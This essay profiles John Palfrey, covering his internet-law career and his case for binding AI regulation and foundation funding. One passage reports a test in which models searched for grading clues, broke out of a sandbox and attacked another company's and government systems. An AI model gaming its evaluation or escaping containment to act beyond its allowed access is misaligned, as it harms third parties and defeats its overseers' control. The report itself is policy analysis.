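# John Palfrey on AI, philanthropy and democracy

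## John Palfrey's career and earlier writing on the internet

John Palfrey is an American legal scholar of the internet and, since 2019, the president of the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large private charity in Chicago. In op-eds, speeches and annual essays, he argues that the law should set binding limits on the companies that build artificial intelligence, and that foundations should pay for research and advocacy independent of those companies. As president, he has influence over hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Since much of the expertise on AI is inside a few companies, grants of that size help determine which outside researchers, journalists and campaigners can afford to work on the subject. MacArthur is one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that began in October 2025.

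Palfrey worked in law and education before moving into philanthropy. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Palfrey was executive director of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society (now the Berkman Klein Center), a research institute on internet law and policy, from 2002 to 2008. Palfrey also held a chair at Harvard Law School, served as vice dean in charge of its library, and later led Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Andover, Massachusetts, before joining MacArthur. Palfrey still teaches at Harvard, where the current course is "Technology and the Public Interest". Palfrey's most recent book, listed in the University of Chicago's *John Palfrey*, is *Wired Wisdom*, a guide to ageing well online, written with Eszter Hargittai.

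A private foundation is a charity usually funded by one donor, family or company rather than by the public. Its invested money is called the endowment, and the share it spends on its charitable purposes each year is called the payout. US tax law requires a payout of at least roughly 5 percent of the value of the investments, counting both grants and the reasonable costs of making them. MacArthur has assets of about $8 billion, so it must spend at least roughly $400 million a year. As long as the investments earn more than the payout plus inflation, the endowment keeps its value and the foundation can continue indefinitely. A foundation can spend faster than the law requires, but it will then have less to spend later.

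### Section 230 and self-regulation

Throughout his career, much of Palfrey's writing about technology companies has concerned how far the law should let them regulate themselves, setting and enforcing their own rules without legal compulsion. The central US internet statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

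The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2018), in *Zeran v. AOL essay*, explained the provision by comparing a website with a newspaper. If the *New York Times* prints a reader's letter that defames somebody, the victim can sue the newspaper as well as the letter's author, because the newspaper edits what it prints and is therefore responsible for it. An online platform that carries the same words is almost entirely safe from such a suit, however much or little it moderates. The author remains liable but seldom has much money.

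The immunity does not extend to copyright or criminal law. It was meant partly to encourage self-regulation by letting a service remove offensive material without becoming liable, as an editor would be, for everything it missed. The advocacy group Common Sense Media gives the same account in *The Internet's "Safe Harbor" Is Not Safe for Kids*, but argues that this approach failed because a company that does nothing is just as protected as one that removes offensive material.

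### The books on young people, filtering and connected systems

Palfrey's best-known book, *Born Digital*, written with the legal scholar Urs Gasser and first published in 2008, examines how this lightly regulated internet affects young people. Its subject is "digital natives", whom Harvard Law School's *Protecting and learning from digital natives* defines as people born after 1980 whose first media were digital. Palfrey and Gasser drew on interviews with digital natives in several countries and on other scholars' research, and tried to separate the dangers that deserved attention from those the press had exaggerated.

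*Born Digital* found that most young people did not grasp how exposed their information was, and it recommended tactful oversight by parents and schools. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book treated the United States' failure to regulate data mining by search engines, which could assemble a file on a person from cradle to grave, as a more serious problem, and it described Europe's data protection as much more effective. The book was hopeful about learning and opposed simply taking children offline, since they would not learn to handle what is there.

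The book assigns responsibility in widening circles, from the young person at the centre to family and friends, teachers and coaches, software companies, and finally the state and the police. This draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that markets, social norms, computer code and law constrain how people behave online. Palfrey and Gasser wanted all four to work together. When they revised the book in 2016, Gasser told Harvard Law School, in *Born Digital redux*, that "shared responsibility" was still its biggest lesson. An obvious weakness of the scheme is that when so many parties share responsibility, it can end up with none of them. The important question is therefore how much the law should do when the inner circles fail, and Palfrey answered it more fully in an essay two years after the first edition.

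In *The Challenge of Developing Effective Public Policy*, Palfrey (2010) looked at the standard American approach to privacy, "notice and choice", in which a website publishes its data practices and a user who carries on is taken to have agreed. The approach depends on users reading the notice. Research on young people showed that they cared about privacy, particularly from parents and teachers, and that those who knew of a risk changed their settings, gave false details or stayed away. But most young people, like most adults, never read privacy policies, so they could consent to losing privacy they cared about.

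Palfrey asked companies to make protective settings the default, so that the least skilled users would be covered, and urged parents to talk with children more and monitor them less. The essay also called for a rethink of the "self-regulatory framework" for personal data and for "substantive legal protections", with public officials as a backstop when other measures failed. It did not draft those protections. (The MacArthur Foundation, as it happens, paid for the working group behind this research, nine years before Palfrey became its president.)

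Palfrey also wrote about governments as the source of the danger. With Ronald Deibert, Rafal Rohozinski and Zittrain, he edited *Access Denied* (2008), a survey of state internet filtering by the OpenNet Initiative, a research partnership that included the Berkman Center. The researchers tried to load long lists of web addresses from inside about forty countries and compared the results with those from an unfiltered connection. They found blocking in more than half of the countries, and further volumes followed. These studies help to explain why Palfrey's later proposals are cautious about state power, which a government can use to protect users but also to decide what they may read.

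*Interop* (2012), again with Gasser, is about the effects of letting systems exchange data and work together. Such connection lets customers switch suppliers and newcomers build on what exists, but it also lets security failures and leaks of personal data spread from one system to the next. Palfrey and Gasser concluded that the aim should be the right amount of connection for each case, and that mandates were only one of several ways governments could bring it about. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst sceptical of regulation, praised the book's balance on the blog Technology Liberation Front but objected that its standard for when government should step in was open-ended. The objection is fair, because a case-by-case test gives regulators little guidance and makes it hard for companies to predict when they will intervene.

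### The 2008 Internet Safety Technical Task Force

In 2008 Palfrey had to apply this way of thinking to a political dispute. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, had been pressing social networks to verify users' ages, mainly because they feared sexual predators. That January MySpace, then a leading social network, agreed with 49 of them (Texas stayed out) to organise a task force on online safety tools, with a focus on checking identity. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Task Force Project Plan* (2008) records that members joined at MySpace's invitation and that the charter included assessing age verification. Palfrey chaired the group, and the Berkman Center directed it. The 29 member organisations included Facebook, Google, Microsoft, child-safety charities and firms that sold identity checks.

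One of the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's advisory boards, led by the researcher danah boyd, first reviewed existing American studies of harm to minors online. Another then assessed 40 technologies submitted by vendors and others. Eight social networks also described their own safety measures. The final report, *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats. Sexual crimes that began online typically involved teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. A minor's family life and psychological state predicted danger better than the use of any particular site.

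The task force found promise in many of the tools but no single fix, and it advised the attorneys general against endorsing any one technology. It had practical doubts about age verification. Thierer, who was also a member, reproduced the main passages in the Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009). Remote checks rely on public records, and adults have many more of these than children do, so the checks can help keep children out of a site for adults but cannot create a space that admits only children. An adult with bad intentions is also unlikely to submit true details to a site for minors, unlike an honest buyer in a shop, who wants the check to succeed. A central store of identity data would create privacy and security risks, and age checks would not stop minors from harassing each other.

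Several attorneys general were angry about the findings. In January 2009, a trade-press article, *Study blasted for downplaying online threats to children*, reported that Henry McMaster of South Carolina had called them "as disturbing as they are wrong" and withdrawn his state from the working group. McMaster cited 147 arrests that a state task force formed in 2004 had made for online solicitation of children. According to Scientific American's *Social networking pedophilia*, Connecticut's Richard Blumenthal objected that the report played down the threat from predators, relied on outdated research and offered no specific plan. Others said that when they posted the profile of an invented teenage girl, they received solicitations immediately.

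Palfrey put some of these objections to boyd at a public lunch in February 2009, where David Weinberger took live notes (*Internet Safety Technical Task Force*, 2009). boyd replied that the researchers' newest data showed the same pattern, and that nearly all of the 2008 arrests in Pennsylvania came from police stings, mostly in chat rooms; only three involved social networks. That answers McMaster fairly well, because a count of arrests shows that predators exist, which nobody denied, but is little evidence of how common they are compared with other dangers, or of where they operate.

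The complaint about old research is harder to dismiss, because the report concedes that much of the work on police cases predated social networks. In the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Statements from Members of the Task Force* (2008), Aristotle protested that the group had never asked MySpace for its data on more than 50,000 convicted sex offenders found on the site. Aristotle, a member company, sold identity checks and so had a commercial interest. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a Washington advocacy group, accused MySpace of renting Harvard as a private think tank. Palfrey answered at the lunch that the work was unpaid. This addresses the charge of personal gain, but not the companies' place on the task force or their control of the data. Kathryn Montgomery, a communications scholar at American University, thought the industry had got the report it wanted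 and also that the report was right about the risks.

The task force's work on the technology is now partly out of date, though better age checks do not change its finding about harassment by peers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* lists many US states, Britain, the European Union and Australia among the places that have begun to adopt age checks for various online services. Information Age's *Age assurance tech viable but problems abound* reported that an Australian trial found checks against official documents "technically mature".

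### Palfrey on Section 230 before 2019

Palfrey declined to endorse a technical mandate, but he did not want to leave safety to the companies. In *Born Digital*, he and Gasser had already called the immunity under Section 230 "too broad" and said that parents should be able to sue a social network for negligence. Thierer challenged the proposal in a written debate that the technology site Ars Technica published in March 2009 and Harvard Law School reprinted in *Palfrey on Ars Technica on the future of online obscenity*.

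Palfrey credited Section 230 with helping both free expression and the technology industry to thrive, and agreed that courts had mostly read it correctly, but he faulted the law as written. If a child meets a stranger online who then physically harms them, and the parents sue the service, a judge applying Section 230 dismisses the case without asking whether the service was careless. This is roughly what happened when a girl known as Julie Doe sued MySpace in Texas. Palfrey wanted judges to apply an ordinary negligence test, asking whether the company took reasonable steps to protect its users. What counted as reasonable would change as risks and good practice changed.

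Palfrey expected the large networks to win such cases, and saw "no chance" that MySpace would be liable given its precautions at the time. He therefore thought the benefit would come less from damages than from giving companies a reason to keep improving, and they might even compete on safety. Lawsuits would also make internal documents public and show what companies did.

Thierer asked how far liability would extend. Some lawmakers already wanted to hold networks liable for not verifying every user's age, and a vague duty could grow to include that. He warned that large companies could afford the lawyers, but small ones might close or never start, which would entrench the leaders. Sites might also move abroad, and if Congress reopened the statute, it might make changes unrelated to child safety.

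Palfrey conceded that the change would chill some speech and innovation and would weigh more heavily on small providers, but judged both harms acceptable in exchange for safer children. Palfrey thought the change should apply to most online intermediaries, not only social networks, but was undecided on its exact form. The three possibilities Palfrey named were an exception for certain safety matters, a single set of conditions that any intermediary would have to meet to keep its protection, and a lighter duty to help in legal proceedings and perhaps to keep records for a time. Thierer's point about small firms is the strongest in the exchange, because the cost of a case can ruin a firm that would have won it. Neither side estimated how often that would happen or how many children the change would protect, so the disagreement is about which error each was more willing to risk.

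Palfrey said at the February lunch that the proposal was very unpopular. The idea now has more support. According to NAAG's *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress* (2026), 40 attorneys general backed the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act over the House's in February 2026, partly because of the duty of care. This is the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and any negligence claim depends on it.

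Palfrey's call for binding limits on AI companies, in a 2023 op-ed in *The Hill*, continues a view already in print in 2008 and does not mark a conversion from internet libertarianism. His preferred method of regulation did change. In 2009 he wanted courts to judge companies under a general standard after someone had been hurt, and he was wary of officials who prescribed particular technologies in advance. He was also more willing then to take companies at their word, and his confidence that MySpace would escape liability rested largely on what the company had told the task force about itself.

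## The case for binding limits on AI companies

Palfrey argued for AI legislation in *Underregulating tech is a relic of the 90s*, published in The Hill in November 2023. ChatGPT was almost a year old, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI about two weeks earlier. Palfrey wanted Congress to go further and put "guardrails" into law, his usual word for limits on how companies build technology and how people use it.

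Palfrey's argument starts in the 1990s, when American policymakers left digital technology alone, partly for fear of stifling innovation and partly because of a "cyberlibertarian" view, promoted by technology companies, that the internet deserved different treatment from everything before it. Congress then passed Section 230, and companies did not have to answer for the harm their platforms caused. Palfrey's examples include sexual harassment, revenge porn, voter suppression and eating disorders. He argued that AI could compound these harms if Congress again failed to set limits. The companies' own safeguards were no substitute, because researchers had just shown that the safeguards were easy to break and that even well-meant customisation, such as adapting a model to tutor children, could weaken them.

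The argument is weakest where it links Section 230 to the harms. The First Amendment protects much hateful and misleading speech, so many victims would have no claim even without the immunity. Palfrey cites a lawsuit by dozens of states against Meta, but they brought it despite Section 230, by challenging the product's design and the company's public statements about it. He also wrote that the Supreme Court had upheld the status quo earlier that year, but the justices decided the case against Twitter on other grounds and declined to consider Section 230 in the case against Google.

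Palfrey asked Congress to:

- make law of the order's requirement, as he described it, that companies carefully test new technologies before release;
- create incentives for AI tools that serve people equitably;
- close the "most dangerous loophole" in Section 230 (he did not say which one that was);
- support digital rights and set guidelines for AI development.

Biden's order was a weaker basis for a statute than this suggests. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but gave officials no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and Congress had not put the order's testing rules into law. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, under which the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable of their time, before release (Cameron,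 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies may decline, and officials cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Trump's revocation of Biden's order supports Palfrey's preference for a statute, since a new president can undo an order immediately.

### From product testing to criminal liability

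In *Future Problem-Solving*, a *Dædalus* essay mainly about philanthropy, Palfrey (2025) repeated that the industry had not kept its promises to regulate itself. He set aside "existential questions", such as whether AI could end human life, as worthy of attention but well covered elsewhere. He also counted Biden's order among the building blocks already in place for a new policy, although Trump had revoked it months before he wrote the essay in the spring of 2025.

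By September 2026 the questions he had set aside were in the news. On the 12th, the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms appeared to agree that they should moderate the pace of development. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had published an essay urging it. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, called this "not enough, but a good thing", and noted that these companies had a long record of moving ahead quickly. He endorsed genuine outside verification of companies' methods for making models behave as intended, guardrails on technical development, and international cooperation, perhaps by treaty. His main demand in 2023 had concerned products about to reach the public, but he now wanted limits on the work that comes before them.

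Palfrey (2026) went further on 30 November in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?*, writing of companies that promise to regulate themselves, "They don't, and they won't." He argued that their incentives differ from the public's and that decades of evidence show the result. He called for "publicly-supported limits", commitments from more than one country, and civil and criminal liability high enough to deter anyone with "reason to know" that a technology they release could harm humans.

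"Reason to know" is close to the negligence standard Palfrey proposed for social networks in 2009. Such a standard is ordinary for damages but low for prison, because serious crimes usually require proof that the defendant knew of the danger or consciously ignored it, and almost any technology could harm somebody. The demand is easier to defend if the criminal part applies only to people who knowingly ignore a grave risk. Civil damages come after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, which is a good reason to want limits in advance as well.

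In November, Palfrey welcomed public concern about existential risk, or "calamity tomorrow", especially where it helps to produce guardrails, but he did not say how likely he thought a calamity was. He was also suspicious of some warnings from AI companies. Responding to a warning by Alexandr Wang of Meta that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people can control, Palfrey wrote that when one company after another says the same thing, he suspects each wants to show that its technology is as advanced as its rivals'.

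Advertising does not explain all the warnings about AI, though it may well explain some. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) mention Jacob Coxon, who left a research job at Anthropic in September and wrote that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither had a product to sell. MacCarthy and Beier think many developers sincerely expect somebody to build dangerous AI and conclude that they had better do it first. In any case, a company's motive for issuing a warning is poor evidence about whether the warning is true.

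### The essay against the AI arms race

Palfrey had already attacked the same reasoning as applied to competition between countries, in an essay on the "AI arms race", the idea that one country or company must win at AI. He wrote it for Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge University. The full book came out on 29 June 2026, and a shorter working edition was ready for a meeting on 13 January. The MacArthur Foundation's copy of the essay is undated, but Palfrey mentions the start of Humanity AI, so he cannot have finished it before October 2025.

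Palfrey objects that talk of a race rewards speed and dominance, and shifts attention from how AI can serve people to who wins. Most countries then have no say, while a few gather power. Foundations work in coalitions because none can solve a large problem alone, and he offers this as a "blueprint for global powers". The comparison is weak because a foundation that cooperates gives up some credit and control, whereas a government that holds back may face a stronger adversary. The essay relies more on its historical precedents, which need some correction.

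Palfrey describes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the product of philanthropic and state support. Foundations may have contributed to the earlier science, but two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the panel in 1988, and its members are governments. The Global Methane Hub is a better example of philanthropy's role, because foundations put hundreds of millions of dollars into it after the 2021 climate summit. Palfrey says the summit brought methane commitments from "all the major emitting countries", but China, India and Russia did not join the Global Methane Pledge.

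He also credits the G20 with the first intergovernmental standards on AI, in 2019, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted principles that May, and the G20 drew on them in June. The G20 version is still the more useful precedent for Palfrey because China belongs to the G20 but not the OECD. France and Canada did lead the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 without China.

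These cases refute the claim that countries cannot cooperate on AI. They support binding limits much less, because the methane pledge, the AI principles and the partnership are all voluntary, as are the company promises that Palfrey rejects. Nuclear arms-control treaties, which he does not discuss, would be a closer precedent, because rivals accepted limits on their most important weapons and, in some treaties, inspections. Verity Harding, who led the anthology, takes a position that is easier to defend. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), she accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI but argues that calling this competition an arms race makes matters worse.

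### Innovation and China

In 2023 Palfrey dismissed the fear that regulation would stifle innovation as a relic of the 1990s. Defenders of light regulation now have a better argument. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) argues that AI can change within weeks while the federal government takes years, so a law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date. Few outsiders then worried about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The article also argues that the threat of regulation already restrains companies, with the national security agencies as watchdog. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise resists the constant calls to "future proof" the law against new technology. Some defenders of light regulation still don't want to leave companies alone, as the title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to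 Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) shows.

Palfrey's own op-ed is an example of the problem. His main request in 2023 was a law requiring tests before public release. That law would not by itself have dealt with models that caused harm while companies were still testing them, as happened in 2026. The best reply is that Congress can set a general duty and leave the detail to a regulator or the courts, so that the standard can change as the technology does. A threat of regulation also works only if companies believe it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

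The argument about China is harder for Palfrey to answer. MacCarthy and Beier compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both slowed down. A federal law can solve this among American companies because it binds them all, so none loses to a domestic rival by complying. That is probably the strongest reason to prefer law to voluntary restraint, and Palfrey does not use it. But a federal law does not bind Chinese companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Holly Buck's objection that a halt on building data centres would change the geopolitics of AI development without stopping it.

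Palfrey's limits fall well short of a halt, and a company need not lose its lead because of mandatory tests. In November he called it a mistake to build something just because "some other humans will". But in September he had valued treaties because they could remove the risk of a rival nation "gaining a permanent geopolitical edge", thereby conceding that the risk is real. A treaty would need a way for each side to check on the other, and Palfrey does not propose one. He also does not estimate how much innovation would be lost under his limits.

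### Section 230 and the comparison with the internet

The case for Section 230 is also stronger than Palfrey allows. A platform that can be sued over a user's post will usually find it cheaper to delete the post than to investigate. Anybody with a lawyer could then suppress a bad review or a true accusation. Congress narrowed Section 230's immunity in 2018 by making an exception for sex trafficking. Craigslist shut its personal advertisements within days, and the Government Accountability Office found three years later that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence once. This was only one law on one subject, but the results were much as defenders of Section 230 had predicted.

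Closing a loophole in the provision may do little about AI. A chatbot composes its own answers instead of carrying users' posts, so the immunity probably does not cover them. Still, the broader lesson is that an industry that grows up without rules becomes harder to regulate later.

However, lawmakers have not simply repeated what they did in the 1990s. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Palfrey's September 2026 description of "very few meaningful limits from governments of any kind" was more accurate about Washington than about the states or Europe.

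### Whether humans are still in control

Palfrey ended his November post by arguing that people can still choose. Humans are still "coding computers to do something", he wrote, and "We are not yet out of control." MacCarthy and Beier describe a test OpenAI had run four months earlier, in which models given cybersecurity challenges looked online for answers and for clues about how the company was grading them, instead of solving the problems directly. The models were supposed to be in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the open internet. OpenAI's researchers did not monitor them and gave them all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying. The models eventually broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Other experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States.

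Developers train such models on data and rewards, so "coding" is the wrong word for this. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to escape. During the test, the people running it did not control what the models did. Cotra thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

Palfrey's claim does hold in a broader sense, since people chose to run the test with weak controls and no monitoring, and they can choose differently in the future. This also supports his case for liability, because the harm was foreseeable and better precautions were available. MacCarthy and Beier caution, however, that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can now build. If so, the control Palfrey has in mind is mostly a matter of deciding whether to run such experiments at all, and penalties after an escape would come too late.

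The incident also shows why it matters which jurisdiction regulates AI companies. OpenAI reported it to the European Union's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped to handle such events.

### The bills in Congress and the companies' pledges

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate with demands close to Palfrey's: binding standards set by government, and audits that are both compulsory and independent. Some senators were already pressing for action. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their AI bill. (Blumenthal was among the critics of Palfrey's task force in 2009.)

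By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

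The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, comes closest to what Palfrey wants. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which roughly describes the Hugging Face case. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long wait given how much Palfrey's own demands changed in three months.

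Criminal liability is harder to find. A Senate draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn covers developers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers, but its criminal prohibitions are in a part of the bill that also bars minors from using AI companions. An American statute also cannot make commitments for other countries. The harms Palfrey began with in 2023 are mostly too small or too diffuse for these bills. Biased facial recognition would not count as a catastrophic risk under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

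On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In December six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) added deadlines. They pledged to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to hold a review by independent board members,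 according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

This is more than the words Palfrey expected in September. The planned controls address the right problem, as they should stop models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways. But the companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and none of the dated commitments obliges them to slow down. Anthropic's lobbying gives Palfrey better grounds for doubt. A month after Amodei called for a slower pace, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than before to prevent a dangerous release.

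Compulsory audits would also face a practical difficulty. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that do not yet exist. Outside verification, which Palfrey called a sound idea in September, therefore needs considerable research before a company can pass or fail it, whether the auditor answers to the company or the government.

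## Why MacArthur gives more money to AI work

Palfrey wants foundations to pay for experts who understand AI but do not work for AI companies, because outside checks on those companies require such experts. In the 2025 *Dædalus* essay, he describes AI as left to companies and governments, and he trusts neither to look after the public. Companies mostly pursue profit. Governments want to constrain the technology, but officials often lack the technical skill to do it well, and only a few governments (he names China, the United States and the EU states) have much power over it. Civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, universities and unions) has too little say in how engineers design the systems, who controls the data and who gets the economic benefits.

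Eric Sears, who directs MacArthur's Technology in the Public Interest programme, made a similar case after the European Union agreed its AI Act in December 2023. Companies were spending heavily on lobbying, and Sears expected the next three to five years to be decisive for AI governance, so MacArthur would increase its grants for that work. Neither he nor Palfrey claims that foundations can replace the state. If officials lack technical skill, the direct remedy is for governments to hire more engineers. A foundation can help only a little, but it can pay for advice that does not come from the industry.

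### The *Dædalus* essay

Palfrey calls foundation money "patient capital", because a foundation can support work for decades without needing a profit. He thinks US tax relief for donors who set up endowments would make no sense if foundations only met immediate needs, since the government could tax the income and spend it on those needs itself. But patience is less of an advantage with AI than with most problems if Sears is right that the next few years will determine how governments treat it. A foundation's ability to fund unprofitable work straight away, without asking voters or shareholders, is more useful here.

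Much of the essay is about what AI could do for philanthropy. Palfrey imagines a public tool, decades from now, that would devise possible responses to climate change and rank them by likelihood of success, costs and benefits to different communities, and the time they would take. A funder could use it to find the people best placed to carry out each response, including people with no connections to anyone in power. The tool could also show how problems interact. For example, more nuclear energy might slow climate change but increase the risk of accidents or the spread of weapons, and Palfrey hopes software could make the trade-off clearer.

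Palfrey acknowledges that no such system exists, and he doubts that a perfect one ever will. He concedes that relying on a single system to make these decisions, or even to inform them, might be dangerous. A government would also distrust a "black box", a system whose reasoning it cannot inspect, particularly if the richest countries had built it and its advice went against the government's own interests.

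No ranking can be neutral, either, because somebody has to decide how much a lost job in a coal town counts against a flooded village, and the software would only apply that decision. Governments also have many well-studied options that they do not adopt because voters or industries object, so the lack of a good ranking is probably not the main obstacle to climate policy. The essay criticises the technology industry for treating social problems as technical ones, and the climate tool comes close to the same mistake.

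Palfrey's nearer-term proposals are more practical. He wants funders to pay for large, open datasets that civil society can use cheaply, with constraints to limit dangerous uses. Openness conflicts with those constraints, because once anybody can download a dataset, its publisher has little control over how it is used. A funder would have to make people apply for access to sensitive data and accept that the data was not fully open. Palfrey also suggests paying for ethics training for technology developers, but by his own account companies behave badly because of their incentives, which training does not change.

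Translation is his best example. Many people in Africa and India speak only, or mainly, a language that governments and websites do not use, which can cut them off from public services and the formal economy. Masakhane, an African project, uses AI to translate such languages and develop their vocabulary. Serving a small language brings little profit, so charity can fill this kind of gap. Google and other companies support similar work, and Palfrey warns of a possible conflict of interest if they use the resulting data in their own products without sharing it.

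The essay also covers the Philanthropy Data Commons, which MacArthur and others set up in 2021 to share information about grants. Charities usually write a separate application for every foundation, and each foundation keeps the results in its own system. The project is working to connect these records so that applicants repeat less work and funders can find groups they do not already know. Palfrey hopes it will reduce or even reverse the power foundations have over applicants. A reduction is plausible, but a reversal is not, because the foundation still decides who gets the money.

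### The grants since 2023

MacArthur had funded work on the social effects of AI for several years before it joined nine other foundations in a $200 million pledge in November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the pledge alongside other AI policies. At least part of the total was probably not new money. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* described the ten as "collectively contributing" more than $200 million, but Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said that they "have $200 million invested" in the area. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that some had already begun making grants.

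In February 2025 MacArthur became a founding partner of Current AI, which funds AI as a public good. Current AI began at a summit in Paris with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its founder, Martin Tisné, told Kahn for *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) that the main shortage was of data, not computing power. France's share was €100 million, but Current AI's launch statement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), does not give MacArthur's.

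Current AI has been slow to spend the money. By mid-2026 it had paid out $3.2 million in first grants to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is less than 1 percent of what its backers had committed. Some of the work closely matches Palfrey's essay, including datasets for more than 50 African languages and a pocket device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.

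Humanity AI followed in October 2025. Six of its ten foundations had joined the 2023 pledge. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Members give most of the money as "aligned grants" from their own budgets toward the shared goals. They also contribute to a smaller pooled fund, which the nonprofit Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

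MacArthur announced $10 million of its own aligned grants in February 2026. The eight recipients listed by the MacArthur Foundation account for the whole sum:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Work on AI and national security |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | Advice to policymakers on AI |
| London School of Economics | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
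| New America | $1 million | International dialogue on AI and geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | A network of journalists who investigate AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public debate |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |

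The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The total in Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) included $10 million that the fund had set aside but not yet awarded. Another $8 million went to 12 organisations, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. AI Now and the Pulitzer Center, which MacArthur had just funded directly, received $500,000 each. So did TechEquity, which campaigns against economic harm from technology companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations. Data & Society, another of MacArthur's direct grantees, will lead AI Civics, a $3 million programme that brings people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

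The overlap is awkward for Palfrey, who wants money to reach good ideas without depending on existing relationships. The remaining $10 million may come closer to that goal. Humanity AI (2026) opened it in September to US nonprofits with community-led projects, and specifically invited groups that had not seen themselves as having a role in AI. If a project depends on AI models, the fund prefers open ones, which anyone can download and run, to ones a company controls. Applications closed on 21 October.

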